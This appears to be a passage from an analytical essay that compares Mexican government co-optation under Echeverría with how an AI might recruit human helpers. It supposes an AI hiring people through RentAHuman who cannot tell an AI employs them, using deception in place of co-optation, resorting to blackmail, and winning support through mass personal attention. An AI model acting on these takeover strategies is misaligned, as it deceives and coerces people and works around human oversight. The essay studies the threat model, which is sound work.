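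The calculation assumes that people know whom they are helping. A Mexican graduate who took a ministry job knew that the president was his patron. The workers on RentAHuman could not tell whether their employer was a person. Someone who does an errand without knowing who ordered it has not given up any opposition and will not ask for anything in return for giving it up. For an AI that needed only a few helpers, deception might make co-optation unnecessary. We can learn little about that from Mexico, because its government was trying to change how people behaved towards a regime they knew well.

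Lacking force may also be less of a handicap because anger at violence can offset most of what a government saves by threatening its opponents. Students still held Tlatelolco against Echeverría when he visited their campuses. An AI that had never hurt anyone would not have to overcome that anger, but it would lose this advantage the first time somebody exposed its blackmail.

An AI could also give personal attention to far more people than any politician could. It could answer every letter like the ones students sent Echeverría, at once, in detail and at almost no cost. But most of those students had written to ask for a job, a grant or a recommendation. A recommendation from the president was valuable because other officials would act on it, and one from an AI would help Roberto Quezada only if an employer felt obliged to take notice.
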